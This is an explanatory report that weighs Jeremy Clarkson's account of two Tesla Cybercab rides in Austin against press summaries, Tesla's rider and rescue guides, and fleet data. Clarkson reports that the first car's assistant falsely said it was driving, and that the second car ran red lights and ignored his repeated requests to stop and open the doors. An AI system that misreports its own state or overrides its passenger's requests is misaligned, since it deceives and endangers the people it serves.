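# Jeremy Clarkson's Tesla Cybercab ride in Texas and the evidence on robotaxi safety

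## The Cybercab and Tesla's driverless taxi service

Jeremy Clarkson, the British broadcaster known for the motoring shows *Top Gear* and *The Grand Tour*, wrote in the *Sunday Times* in November 2026 that he had booked two of Tesla's driverless Cybercabs in Texas, and that the first never moved. He said the second ran red lights, braked for obstacles that were not there and kept driving when it reached his destination, according to Potter's summary in *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride*.

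Tesla has several kinds of self-driving car on the road, and much of the argument about a ride like Clarkson's depends on which kind the evidence is about.

### The car and its launch

The Cybercab is a small gold-coloured electric coupé with two seats. It has no steering wheel, pedals or side mirrors, according to Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), written for fire crews and other rescuers. In the guide, Tesla classes the car as Level 4 on the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation set by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver constantly watches the road. At Level 3 the car monitors the road itself but may require the human to take over. At Level 4 the car drives itself within set limits, such as a mapped service area, and needs no human to take over. Level 5 would remove those limits.

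An automation level describes how the maker has divided the work between car and human. It doesn't measure how well the car drives, and Tesla assigned this one itself. Bryant Walker Smith, a University of South Carolina law professor who works on the regulation of automated cars, told Roy, a Reuters reporter, that nothing public suggested Tesla was close to safely running a car without controls across a wide range of conditions.

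A Cybercab has no steering wheel or brake pedal, but taking one is much like taking any other taxi ordered by app. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), the passenger enters a destination inside the service area, and the car arrives with its front light bar lit in the colour shown in the app. A door opens when the car detects the passenger's phone. The passenger buckles up and touches Start Ride on the central screen. During the trip, the passenger can change the destination, ask the car to pull over or talk to Robotaxi Support, the Tesla staff who speak through the car's microphone and speakers.

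Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, unveiled the Cybercab in October 2024. The first one left the production line in Texas in February 2026 (TechRadar, *Tesla hails the arrival of its first Cybercab*, 2026), and by July Tesla employees were taking rides at the Austin factory, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Musk sent dozens of Cybercabs onto the streets of Austin on 3 September, the day of an invitation-only launch event (Condon, *‘A Storm of Cybercabs’*, 2026). Paid public rides began the next day, if Basenor's *Tesla Cybercab Is Live* (2026), a vendor's blog post, has the date right. They covered only parts of Austin at first, according to Alvarez's *Tesla confirms Cybercab rides are only launching in Austin, TX to start* (2026). Tesla has since begun selling the car to private buyers, who must also pay for a subscription of $299 a month, according to Klender's *Tesla Cybercab goes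 on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* (2026).

A car without controls needs a legal route onto American roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes federal vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and can order recalls, but manufacturers certify their own cars without needing its approval before sale. A manufacturer whose car falls short of the standards can apply for an exemption, though NHTSA caps exempt cars at 2,500 a year. Roy reported that Lars Moravy, Tesla's engineering chief, has said the cap will not apply to the Cybercab. Tesla certified the car itself instead of seeking an exemption. The day after the launch, NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla and evaluating the rollout (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). It has since asked Tesla to explain the certification.

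### Cybercabs, Model Y taxis and owners' cars

The Cybercab joined an existing taxi service. Tesla opened Robotaxi, its ride-hailing business, in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Y SUVs, each with a safety monitor on board to step in if something went wrong. Rides without a monitor began in January 2026, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). These Model Ys still have a steering wheel and pedals, and they differ little from the ones Tesla sells. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in July that they have the standard onboard computer plus an extra communications module on the rear window and a washer for the rear camera (*特斯拉FSD v15早期版本已上路，Robotaxi车队率先搭载*, 2026).

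Far more people know Tesla's software from their own cars. Tesla reported 1.74 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or supervised FSD, for the third quarter of 2026, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's results. Supervised FSD is an SAE Level 2 system, so the owner has to sit behind the wheel and keep watch. Tesla's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* warns that the driver may have to intervene on narrow roads with oncoming cars, in construction zones and at complex intersections. Owners cannot yet send their cars out to earn fares. Tesla aims to add the first customer-owned Model Ys to its fleet in the second quarter of 2027, according to *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* (Mehrotra, 2026).

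All of these cars rely on cameras and the same family of software, so a fault in one is a good reason to look for it in the others, but little more than that. As Condon noted, US regulators are looking into dozens of incidents in which Teslas on the supervised software ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Those cars ran earlier versions of the software, and each had a human in the driving seat who was supposed to catch the mistake, so the incidents don't show how often a Cybercab runs a red light in Austin. Similarly, a clean record from Model Ys with a monitor aboard may be partly due to the monitor, and the Cybercab has no seat from which a monitor could drive.

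### How the car drives

Most companies in this business give their cars more than one way of sensing the road. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet and Tesla's main US rival, combines cameras with radar and with lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Tesla uses no lidar or radar. Its cars have to work out from video alone how far away a thing is and how large. In outline, the driving goes like this:

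1. Cameras around the car film the road in every direction.
2. Neural networks interpret the video. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, adjusted in training on examples, where a conventional program would follow rules that an engineer wrote. Here it has to pick out lanes, vehicles, people and traffic signals, and estimate where each one is and how it is moving.
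3. The system settles on a path: which lane to take, whether to stop, how to get round a parked van.
4. It sends commands to the steering, motor and brakes, and starts again with the next images.

In older self-driving systems, those steps were separate programs, each built and tuned by its own engineers, and each passed its results to the next. Tesla has merged them into one network that it trains as a whole, from camera images to controls, according to Ashok Elluswamy, who runs the company's AI work. "The gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs," he wrote in a post that Teslarati quoted. A gradient here is a calculation of how each number inside the network should change to make the output slightly better. Elluswamy means that training can use a steering error to correct the parts of the network that interpret the images as well as the parts that choose the path. The four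 steps above therefore describe the job the software does and don't correspond to separate parts of it.

*A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, a set of notes on a talk that Elluswamy gave in October 2025, conveys the scale. The network takes in 30 seconds of video from seven cameras, at 36 frames a second and 5 million pixels a frame. Divide each frame into patches of 5 by 5 pixels and the total is

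$$\frac{7 \times 36 \times 30 \times 5{,}000{,}000}{25} \approx 1.5 \text{ billion patches},$$

which the notes round up to 2 billion. (The camera count varies with the source; Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* gives the Cybercab eight.) To the video Tesla adds the navigation route for the next few miles, readings of the car's speed and motion 100 times a second, and sound. What comes out is two numbers, the next steering command and the next acceleration.

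Elluswamy listed interpretability and safety guarantees among the main difficulties of building a car this way. Because the system takes in so much data and produces so little output, it is hard to establish afterwards why the car acted as it did, and even harder to prove in advance that it will never do a particular thing.

Tesla has said little about the software version in the Cybercab. In July 2026, Elluswamy told investors on a call that the Robotaxi fleet was running early versions of FSD v15, the successor to the v14 software then in owners' cars, but the public fleet at that time consisted of Model Ys. IT之家 reported that Tesla had planned seven major improvements for v15 and that the early versions contained about 40% of the intended changes. The finished network is to have roughly 10 billion parameters, compared with 1 billion in v14, according to the Chinese technology column *特斯拉Robotaxi下月冲24小时*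 (小编聊科技, 2026). On 4 September, with Cybercabs now on the road, Elluswamy wrote on X that the next part of v15 would make round-the-clock service possible in a month or so. He did not say which part he meant, or whether Cybercabs or Model Ys would get it first.

Judging from the fleet as a whole, Clarkson's car probably ran an unfinished build of v15, but only Tesla could say which one.

### Cities and fleet size

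By mid-November 2026 Tesla was offering driverless rides in eight cities. The service had been running for some months in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. CultureMap Fort Worth's *Driverless Tesla Robotaxis are now cruising on Fort Worth streets* (2026) reports that it started in Fort Worth on 2 November, covering about 145 square miles. CultureMap San Antonio's *Tesla officially rolls out Robotaxi service in San Antonio* (2026) reports that it started there a week later. Tesla also carries passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, but with a driver supervising because of California's rules.

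Most of these places have only Model Ys. Tesla offered the public Cybercab rides only in Austin until about 19 November, when it added Dallas, as Kothari reported in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. Clarkson's rides must therefore have been in Austin. Miami is due to get Cybercabs on 10 December.

The counts of cars come almost entirely from outside Tesla. Texas keeps a register of driverless vehicles, which independent trackers copy, using patterns in the vehicle identification numbers to tell Cybercabs from Model Ys. Registration is only a rough guide to how many cars are in service, because the register does not show where a car operates or whether it has ever carried a passenger. IT之家 includes this caution with the mid-November figures in *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Other counts rely on riders who log the cars they see. Hale (2026) presents both kinds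 of count in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*. The site Robotaxi Tracker combines public data with crowd-sourced reports to estimate the whole fleet, and Kothari cited its total in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

| Date (2026) | Number of Tesla vehicles | What the number covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | 420 (375 Model Ys, 45 Cybercabs) | Texas register | 小编聊科技 |
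| Early September | More than 200 | Cars running without a safety monitor, all cities | Condon |
| Mid-November | About 1,300 | Texas register | Potter |
| 17 November | 1,507 (734 Model Ys, 773 Cybercabs) | Texas register | IT之家 |
| Late November | 1,107 Cybercabs | Texas register | Hale |
| Late November | 518 Cybercabs | Logged by riders | Hale |
| 2 December | More than 1,300 | Estimated fleet, all cities | Kothari |

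The two November totals are more consistent than they look, because Tesla registered 201 vehicles on the afternoon of 17 November, all but one of them Cybercabs. The total before that was 1,306. December's "more than 1,300" is close to that number only by coincidence, since it is an estimate of the fleet in every city, not a count from the Texas register. Some of the Cybercabs that riders had not logged were surely in service unnoticed, but others were still waiting to start. A video from mid-November showed more than 50 parked in Dallas before the service there had opened.

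When Clarkson took his ride, the Cybercab fleet was very new and had a few hundred cars at most, fewer than any of the later totals. The register listed 45 Cybercabs around the launch and 573 from the end of October until 17 November, several days after his column came out.

On 2 December, Tesla announced that its Robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles, but did not make clear whether that included miles driven with a monitor aboard or in testing before paid rides began. Waymo had passed 200 million miles by August, and in early September had more than 4,000 cars in 14 cities. Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week in October, and Musk declared the contest over, but Waymo was still driving about seven times Tesla's weekly distance nationwide, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026).

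## Clarkson's account of the two rides

Clarkson described his two bookings in a *Sunday Times* column titled "Stop the driverless cab, I want to get off". This account relies on news reports that summarised and quoted the column, not on the column itself, so some details may be missing or changed.

The earliest known of those reports, *تاكسي تسلا ذاتي القيادة يتمرد على إعلامي «توب غير» ويرفض التوقف* (2026), is in Arabic. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan published it on 11 November, relaying an article from the American site Autoblog. Two days later, Potter published the fullest English summary on the car site Motor1. *Jeremy Clarkson tries out the Tesla Cybercab in Texas* (Renesis, 2026), published on 16 November, tells less of the story but quotes more of Clarkson's words.

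All of these reports, including those of the red lights, rely on Clarkson's word alone, and some outlets drew on each other. The Serbian item *Clarkson isprobao Teslin robotaksi* (2026) credits a Croatian site and Motor1. *Джеремі Кларксон протестував Tesla Cybercab*, from the Ukrainian site Auto24, names the *Sunday Times* as its source but gives the same events as Potter in the same order, followed by much the same background on the Austin fleet.

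### The first booking

The first Cybercab stopped round the corner from the pickup point set in the app, so Clarkson had to walk to it. After he got in, the car did not move, although its voice assistant told him it had already set off for his destination. Eventually a Tesla representative spoke to him over the car's loudspeaker and advised him to cancel the ride and order another car.

A parked taxi poses little danger, so taken alone the first booking is a case of bad service. But the assistant was wrong about the most basic fact of the trip, whether the car was moving. That matters for the second ride, where Clarkson's only explanation for the car's failure to stop came from its own messages. After the first booking, there is not much reason to trust those messages as a guide to what the driving software was doing.

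He had also just learned that Tesla staff could talk to him through the car. Neither Potter nor Al Bayan mentions whether he spoke to them again once the second car started to worry him. It also isn't clear whether Clarkson asked for help in the first car or somebody at Tesla noticed that it was going nowhere with a passenger inside.

### The second booking

The replacement came within minutes, and for a while the ride was uneventful. Al Bayan reports that Clarkson found the way the car dealt with traffic reassuring. He talked to the assistant about Tottenham Hotspur, the London football club, to see how it handled a subject unrelated to driving.

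Then the driving got worse. The car ran red lights ("a few", in Renesis's summary) and braked hard for obstacles that Clarkson said were not there. It also had trouble with what the reports call an autonomous shopping cart. According to Potter, the cart crossed the Cybercab's path and the car struggled to respond, while Al Bayan reports that the car stopped in front of the cart and could not find a way round it.

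Nobody explains what this cart was. Clarkson probably meant one of the small wheeled robots that deliver food and groceries, since supermarket trolleys don't normally drive themselves, and the name may be his joke. If so, this is the least alarming item on the list, because stopping for a robot and then hesitating is a safer mistake than failing to stop.

When the Cybercab reached Clarkson's destination, it kept going, with a message that it was looking for a safe place to pull over. It passed several places that he thought were suitable. According to Al Bayan, he repeatedly asked it to stop and open the doors, but it did neither. tportal's *Jeremy Clarkson sjeo u Teslin robotaksi pa proživio neugodno iskustvo* (2026), a Croatian report, also says the car would not stop or open its doors, and both outlets say this worried him most. The car eventually stopped but set off again before he was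 out, then stopped a second time and let him out. None of the reports mentions a collision or an injury.

Clarkson said the worrying part lasted about ten minutes. In the passage Renesis quotes, he compared the car's behaviour to an "electronic hot flush" and said he had no way to intervene.

That last remark is the most important one in the column and the hardest to interpret. The Cybercab has a Stop button in the ceiling which, according to Tesla, requests an immediate pull-over and connects the passenger to Robotaxi Support. Al Bayan noted that Tesla's instructions also describe several ways to open the doors, and that nothing in Clarkson's story explains why the car did not respond. It is unclear from the reports whether he spoke to the assistant, tapped the touchscreen, used the app or pressed the button. If he pressed the button and the car drove on, an emergency control failed, which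 would be far more serious than anything else in the column. If he only spoke to the assistant, he may not have known about the button. That would still be a problem for Tesla, because taxi passengers don't generally study a manual first, but it would need a different remedy.

### Differences between the reports

The outlets report the same main events but differ on when they happened. In Potter's version, the car ran red lights and braked for no reason on the way, then failed to stop at the end. In Al Bayan's, the ride went well until the car neared the destination, and all the alarming events happened after that.

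| | Potter | Al Bayan | Renesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the trouble starts | On the way, after a normal start | Near the destination | Not specified |
| Red lights | Before the destination | Once the car is near the destination or past it | "A few", at no stated point |
| Requests to stop and open the doors | Not described | Repeated, with no effect | Not described |
| End of the ride | Car passes usable places; final stop not described | Car stops, drives on, stops again and lets him out | Not described |
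| Clarkson on using one in London | Would "give it a miss" | No longer keen (paraphrase) | Would "stick with Mr Crikey" |

The order of events affects what seems to have gone wrong. In Potter's version, the car had at least two separate faults: it ran lights on an ordinary stretch of its route, and later it couldn't finish the trip. In Al Bayan's, the only underlying problem may have been ending the ride, with the red lights and braking coming as the car searched for somewhere to stop. Potter's article describes ten anxious minutes at an unspecified point in the ride, while in Al Bayan's these are the minutes when the passenger wanted to get out but couldn't.

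Al Bayan's order of events is somewhat more likely to match Clarkson's. Its report tells the story in sequence and includes small incidents that Potter leaves out, such as the Tottenham conversation and the false stop near the end. Potter splits the story under subheadings and saves the failure to stop for its own section, which may have changed the order. But Al Bayan's report is further from the column, since it came through Autoblog and was then put into Arabic, and Autoblog may have rearranged the events. Al Bayan also mentions the red lights, the braking and the cart in one sentence without saying which came first.

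The ending is a clearer problem. Potter and Renesis both print a closing quotation in which Clarkson compliments Musk's nerve, then the car's looks, and then declines to use one in London. The two quotations make the same points in different words. In Potter's article he says "I'd give it a miss if it ever showed up in London", while in Renesis's he says "I'm afraid I'm going to stick with Mr Crikey". A column has only one last paragraph, so at least one of the articles presents a paraphrase as a direct quotation.

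Renesis's version of the quotation is probably the real one. His article doesn't explain "Mr Crikey", who seems to be someone mentioned earlier in the column, perhaps a London cab driver, and a journalist tidying up a quotation would be unlikely to invent him. Potter's wording is smoother and more general, as a summary would be. His version is also the one that spread. Auto24 translated it into Ukrainian, and the headline of Novinky.cz's Czech report, *Jeremy Clarkson zkoušel Teslu Cybercab*, has Clarkson saying that he would avoid the car. A loose quotation doesn't make Potter wrong about the red lights, but it is a reason not to rely on his exact wording elsewhere, such as on whether the car "slammed" its brakes or merely braked.

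In early September, The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026) reported that Waymo and the Chinese company Baidu were testing cars in London without passengers, and that Uber was preparing to offer customers rides in test cars from the British company Wayve.

### Missing facts

Potter, Al Bayan and Renesis all leave out the date of the ride. Tesla opened the Cybercab to the public in Austin in early September, and the column was out by 11 November, so Clarkson could have taken his ride at any point in those nearly ten weeks. Newspaper columnists often write up a trip weeks later, so the articles appearing in November doesn't mean the ride took place then. Without a date, it is even harder to work out which version of the software the car was running.

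The accounts are almost as vague about the place. Al Bayan, tportal and Renesis all name Austin, but the three fuller accounts give no pickup point, destination or route. They don't name any junction where the car ran a light, and the closest any account comes to a count is "a few". The direction of travel would matter too, because Texas lets drivers turn right on red after stopping, unless a sign forbids it. Britain has no such rule, so a British passenger could in principle mistake a legal turn for an offence. Clarkson has driven in America often enough that this is unlikely to explain all the lights, but anyone could check if the junctions were named. Another possible innocent explanation is that a light changed while the car was already crossing.

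No video has surfaced with the story. Potter's article uses pictures from Tesla and Motor1, and Renesis's uses stills from Amazon Prime Video. It is also unclear whether anyone was in the other seat. People who travel for newspapers and television often have a photographer or producer with them, and if one was there, they could confirm or correct Clarkson's account.

Clarkson presumably has a record of the trip in the app, which should show the time and perhaps the route. Tesla should have far more, because the cameras the car uses to steer film every trip and another camera monitors who is in the cabin. It is not publicly known whether Tesla kept the footage, but if it did, an employee could establish in an afternoon whether the lights were red.

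### Responses

There is no known reply to the column from Tesla or Musk, and none of the reports quotes one from the city of Austin or NHTSA. Several of the articles mention a federal inquiry, NHTSA's review of whether the Cybercab meets federal safety standards. Al Bayan dates that review to September, about two months before the column made news, so it was not a reaction to Clarkson.

Tesla's silence is weak evidence for Clarkson's account. If Tesla had a recording that showed green lights, it would have an obvious reason to publish it, especially against such a famous critic. But companies often ignore bad reviews, and a denial would have brought this one more coverage. Tesla was also slow to respond the last time Clarkson upset the company, taking more than two years to sue.

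### Clarkson's record on Tesla and self-driving cars

That dispute began when the BBC's *Top Gear* reviewed Tesla's first car, the Roadster, in December 2008. Clarkson praised the car's acceleration but said it would run out of charge after 55 miles on the show's track, compared with the 200 Tesla advertised. Viewers saw people pushing a Roadster into a hangar. Clarkson then said that a second Roadster had overheated and that the first one's brakes had broken while it was charging, so the show had no car left to drive.

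Tesla sued in March 2011 for libel and for malicious falsehood, an English legal claim over damaging statements that the speaker knows to be untrue or makes recklessly. Mr Justice Tugendhat (2011) summarised both sides' arguments in *Tesla Motors v BBC*. Tesla argued that neither car had run out of charge or become immobile, and that the brake fault was a blown fuse, which meant only that the driver had to press the pedal harder. The BBC answered that the hangar scene was meant to illustrate what would happen when the battery ran flat. According to its timings, Tesla's people spent about 40 minutes that afternoon repairing the brakes on the silver car, and the grey one was cooling down for about 15 of those minutes, which left no car to film during that time.

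Tesla lost, for reasons that had little to do with whether the review was fair. UK Human Rights Blog's *Top Gear up before Top Judges* (2013) explains the ruling. The libel claim depended on viewers taking the 55-mile figure to mean that Tesla had misled its customers about the range. Tugendhat held that no reasonable viewer would, because flat-out driving on a test track is plainly unlike driving on a road. The malicious falsehood claim failed because Tesla could sue only over showings in the year before it went to court, after 7.4 million people had already watched the first broadcast, and it could not show that these later showings had probably cost it much money. Three appeal judges upheld the decision in March 2013, as *UK court rejects Tesla lawsuit against BBC (Update)* (2013) reported. The BBC had not asked the court to dismiss the case on the ground that the review was true. Tugendhat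 noted that both sides strongly contested the allegations of falsity and malice, and he left them undecided.

The lawsuit does not settle whether Clarkson was at fault, but the court papers give a rare close look at how he and his producers handled facts about a Tesla. In a fairly consistent pattern, the show took faults that had some basis and exaggerated each one. Tesla did not dispute the 55-mile figure for a car driven as *Top Gear* drove it, and Tugendhat observed that even on the company's own case most of the broadcast was true. But the show described a brake pedal that needed a harder push as broken brakes, and it staged a scene of something that had not happened.

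A reader who brings that experience to the Cybercab column would expect an exaggerated account of real events, and Renesis advises some scepticism for much the same reason. Some of Clarkson's claims leave more room for exaggeration than others. "Braked for nothing" depends on what he could see from the passenger's seat, and "several places to stop" depends on what he considers a good one. The ten minutes he reports may have been six. The red-light claim is much harder to exaggerate. He could have turned one red light into a few, but recognising one takes no special expertise, and after decades of reviewing cars he is unlikely to have misread a junction.

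Clarkson was sceptical of driverless cars before the ride. In November 2017 he told *Sunday Times* readers that a car with "a claim of autonomous capability" had made two mistakes in 50 miles on the M4 motorway, either of which could have killed someone. *Jeremy Clarkson warns that driverless cars are dangerous* (Revesz, 2017) called it a driverless car, but Clarkson wrote that he was driving it, so it was presumably an ordinary car with a system that steers and brakes under supervision. He declined to name the car for legal reasons. In the same column he promised to buy a driverless car if its maker would sit in it with folded hands while it drove over Bolivia's Death Road, squeezing past a lorry beside a thousand-foot drop.

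Like the Austin story, the 2017 story is specific enough to be frightening, but nobody can follow it up, because Clarkson doesn't give the make of car or the stretch of road. It also shows that he had firm views on self-driving technology nine years before he got into a Cybercab. tportal reports that he admitted this in the new column, saying he had never been keen on driverless cars but could see the point of them as taxis, which was why he wanted to try one.

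His dislike didn't extend to every Tesla. In 2018 he reviewed the Model X, a large electric SUV, on *The Grand Tour*, and concluded "It's fabulous". Teslarati's *Clarkson reviews Tesla Model X after 10-year hiatus from the Roadster* lists his complaints as the price, the range and the risk of a battery fire. He liked Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, because it let him do other things while the car drove. Nedelea (2021), in *Jeremy Clarkson Doesn't Find Anything Bad With The Tesla Model X*, thought it was the feature that impressed him most. Such praise, only months after the M4 column, suggests that he had no settled grudge against Tesla or self-driving. Nedelea did wonder whether the praise was sincere. The presenters said on the show that they had gone so long without reviewing a Tesla because of the lawsuit, which also gave them a motive to be nice.

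Clarkson has since gone back to mocking Musk. GB News' *Jeremy Clarkson takes swipe at 'ridiculously expensive' Tesla cars* covers a column he wrote while vandals were attacking Teslas in several countries. In it he mocked the cars' prices but sympathised with the company's 125,000 employees and with owners who had bought "in good faith". The Cybercab column is similarly mixed, since he compliments Musk's boldness and the look of the car in both versions of its ending. Clarkson also had a professional reason to prefer a bad ride, because a taxi that arrives on time and stops where it should gives a comic columnist little to write about. That is a reason to suspect him of exaggerating, but a weaker reason to suspect him of inventing the red lights, since Tesla may have the whole trip on video.

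## How a passenger can stop a Cybercab

A Cybercab has a pull-over button, a Stop button and a door lever that ends the trip, and Tesla had published instructions for all three by the day paid rides began. Two of Clarkson's statements are therefore wrong if read literally. He wrote of his ten worrying minutes that "there was absolutely nothing I could do", in the passage that Renesis quotes, and he also wrote that the car had "no back-up controls at all".

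Clarkson may have meant only that he could not intervene directly, which, according to Al Bayan, he explained was because the car had no steering wheel or brake pedal. The same is true for every Cybercab passenger, who can ask the car to stop but cannot brake it. Tesla's documents describe in some detail what the car should do when a passenger asks it to stop, but they don't show whether it did so on Clarkson's ride.

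### The controls in the *Rider Guide*

Tesla published its instructions for passengers and a two-minute video by 3 September, as Alvarez (2026) reported in *Tesla publishes official Cybercab Rider Guide*. The latest known edition of Tesla's *Rider Guide* (2026) is dated 4 September, so it probably covers Clarkson's ride. But Tesla reserves the right to change the car at any time, and a software update could change what a button does before Tesla updates the guide.

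The mildest control is Pull Over, on the touchscreen, which passengers can also request from the app. Tesla recommends it for ending a ride when the situation "is not immediately dangerous". The car should then stop at the side of the road as soon as it safely can, which may take longer on a highway. Tesla sets no time limit and doesn't explain what happens if the car can't identify a safe place to stop. A member of Robotaxi Support "may reach out shortly" through the speakers.

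Tesla reserves the Stop button, in the ceiling between the two dome lights, for emergencies. Pressing it ends the ride, calls Robotaxi Support and makes an "immediate" pull-over request. "Immediate" describes how soon the request is made, not how soon the car stops. The guide's emergency chapter lists the touchscreen and the app as two other ways to make the same request, after which the car looks for a place at the roadside, but the button also lets the passenger talk to a person. Someone who presses Stop in a car that is running red lights can therefore expect it to keep driving for a while.

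As a last resort, a passenger can pull the door lever firmly all the way up. This triggers the emergency mechanical release, which opens the door and should make the car end the trip and stop in its lane. Tesla offers this to passengers who are in imminent danger or whose car has not stopped after a pull-over request. A light pull opens the door once the car has parked but does nothing during a ride. At high speed, even a full pull might only make the car start to pull over, as a touchscreen request would.

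Tesla's instructions on the release are inconsistent and need redrafting. Tesla tells passengers they can use it when a car ignores their request, but then warns them not to use "these methods" unless there is immediate danger, because ending a trip improperly can cause an accident, serious injury or death. If the car won't stop but isn't about to hit anything, Tesla has therefore both allowed the passenger to pull the lever and told them not to. Read strictly, "these methods" also includes the Pull Over button, which Tesla has just recommended for situations that are not dangerous. Elsewhere in the guide, Tesla reserves the release for a car that has lost power. It also warns that using the release can damage the window or trim, and that the glass may shatter if the power is off and the window is fully closed.

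Clarkson also wanted the doors open. Passengers can normally open them from the touchscreen, in the app or with a light pull on the lever, and Tesla tells them to wait for a complete halt except in an emergency. (Al Bayan mentions a button at the side of the door, but in the guide that button is on the outside of the car.) When a Cybercab reaches its destination, it shifts into Park, flashes its hazard lights and shows an icon for opening each door. A car still looking for somewhere to end the trip has not yet done this, and Tesla does not explain whether the ordinary door controls work during a brief halt on the way. A moving taxi ought to keep its doors shut, so this part of Clarkson's complaint is valid only for the moments when the car stood still.

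### Seat belts and open doors

Tesla's *Emergency Response Guide*, from June 2026, describes two more ways to stop the car that Tesla does not suggest to passengers. The car should disengage self-driving and park if a passenger's seat belt comes unbuckled or a cabin door opens and stays open. Tesla wrote this for fire crews who need to be sure a Cybercab will not drive away while they work on it. Tesla recommends blocking the door open, since the car might otherwise start driving itself again.

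The *Rider Guide* is vaguer about unbuckling, saying that the car "might pull over or cancel the ride" if it detects that someone is using a belt improperly. This is probably compatible with the rescuers' guide, which gives no speeds. A car standing at the kerb can park as soon as a belt comes off, while one travelling at 40 mph would first need to find somewhere to stop. Unbuckling would in any case have been a poor choice on Clarkson's ride, because he would have been without a belt in a car that, by his account, was braking hard for things that weren't there.

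The rule about open doors matters more for the end of Clarkson's trip, when the car stopped briefly and then set off again. If he had opened a door during that stop, the car should have stayed put. He complained that the doors would not open, so it is much more likely that they were still shut than that this basic safeguard failed.

### What Robotaxi Support can do

Support staff can talk to the passenger and may look through the cabin camera, which is next to the dome lights. The touchscreen shows an orange indicator when the microphone is in use and a green one when the camera is active. Tesla says the microphone sends audio linked to the passenger's account only when the passenger asks for support or the car detects a safety event. Staff may then review a short recording from around that moment.

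So it is quite possible that nobody at Tesla heard Clarkson ask the car to stop. The *Rider Guide* does not define a safety event, and automatic detection could miss a car running a red light, because a car that had recognised the light as red would presumably have stopped. Under its *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*, Tesla collects cabin-camera and sound data from early-access riders by default, while the *Rider Guide* describes sharing cabin-camera analytics as optional. It is not known which terms applied to Clarkson.

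Tesla staff can remotely switch off a Model Y taxi's self-driving, immobilise the car, unlock its doors and move it out of the road, according to the company's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), published in April. Tesla has a separate plan for the Cybercab. The passages quoted in The Autopian's *The First Responder’s Guide To The Tesla Cybercab Was Released* match the Model Y plan almost word for word, so staff probably have similar powers over the Cybercab. The Model Y plan mostly covers police stops and crashes, and it is unclear whether staff could, or would, switch off a car in moving traffic.

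The best evidence on whether Tesla's remote operators can steer a Cybercab comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a Democratic US senator from Massachusetts. In February 2026 he wrote to seven companies about the people who help their driverless cars from a distance, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published the findings on 31 March. Tesla replied that its operators may "temporarily assume direct vehicle control" as a last resort, according to TechSpot. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. This lets them move a car out of "a compromising position" without waiting for somebody to fetch it, according to Tesla's letter, quoted in eWeek's *Not So Autonomous*. The operators are Tesla employees in Austin and in Palo Alto, California.

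Tesla wrote that letter before the Cybercab entered service, but there is good reason to keep any such limit low, because video takes time to reach an operator and commands take time to get back. If the total delay were half a second, for example, a car going 30 mph would travel 22 feet before the operator's response took effect, while a car going 2 mph would travel about 18 inches. Actual delays differ from company to company, and each company decides for itself how much delay is too much, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

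Under those limits, a remote driver could not have rescued Clarkson from a car running red lights at ordinary speed. Support staff could have talked to him, and once the car had almost stopped, they might have been able to hold it there and unlock the doors. The false stop near the end of his ride may have given them that chance, but someone would have had to be paying attention to his car at that moment. Axios reported that Waymo has about 70 people on duty for some 3,000 cars, roughly one for every 43. None of the seven companies disclosed how often its staff intervene.

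Tesla lets police officers and firefighters, but not passengers, drive a Cybercab by hand. According to Tesla's rescue sheet for the car, uniformed responders can ask Support for control and move it briefly to a safer place. Gizmodo quotes a similar passage from Tesla's manual for responders about moving a working Cybercab with its onboard controls.

A passenger can also call the police to stop the car, though this is excessive if it has only missed a stop. Tesla tells passengers to call 911 before Support in an emergency. According to the plan that The Autopian quotes, a Cybercab should pull over when an emergency vehicle follows it with lights and siren on.

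### What Clarkson could have done

The reports leave open which of these controls Clarkson tried, and each possibility would mean something different about the car.

| What Clarkson may have done | What Tesla designed the car to do | What it would mean if the car drove on |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the voice assistant to stop | Not stated; the *Rider Guide* lists no spoken stop command | He had not used a listed control |
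| Touched Pull Over on the screen or in the app | Look for a safe place at the roadside | The search kept failing, or the car ignored him |
| Pressed the Stop button | Make the same search and connect him to Robotaxi Support | As for Pull Over, and the reports omit the call or it never came |
| Pulled the door lever lightly | Nothing during a ride | Normal behaviour |
| Pulled the door lever fully | Stop in its lane, or possibly pull over at high speed | The last resort failed, unless the car was going fast enough to pull over instead |

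The accounts don't say how Clarkson tried to stop the replacement car, but what they leave out helps a little in narrowing down the possibilities. Clarkson wrote about the Tesla representative who spoke to him in the first car, so he would likely have mentioned it if someone had also spoken to him as the replacement car passed his destination. None of the accounts mentions this, so he probably did not press the Stop button, or he pressed it and nobody answered. He almost certainly did not pull the lever all the way, because he would have told his readers if he had opened the door of a moving taxi. My best guess is that he talked to the assistant, as he had done about football a few minutes earlier.

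If so, Tesla's defenders have a fair point. He had controls, including a button above his head, and at least several minutes to use it. Part of what went wrong was that he didn't know the car or didn't think to look up.

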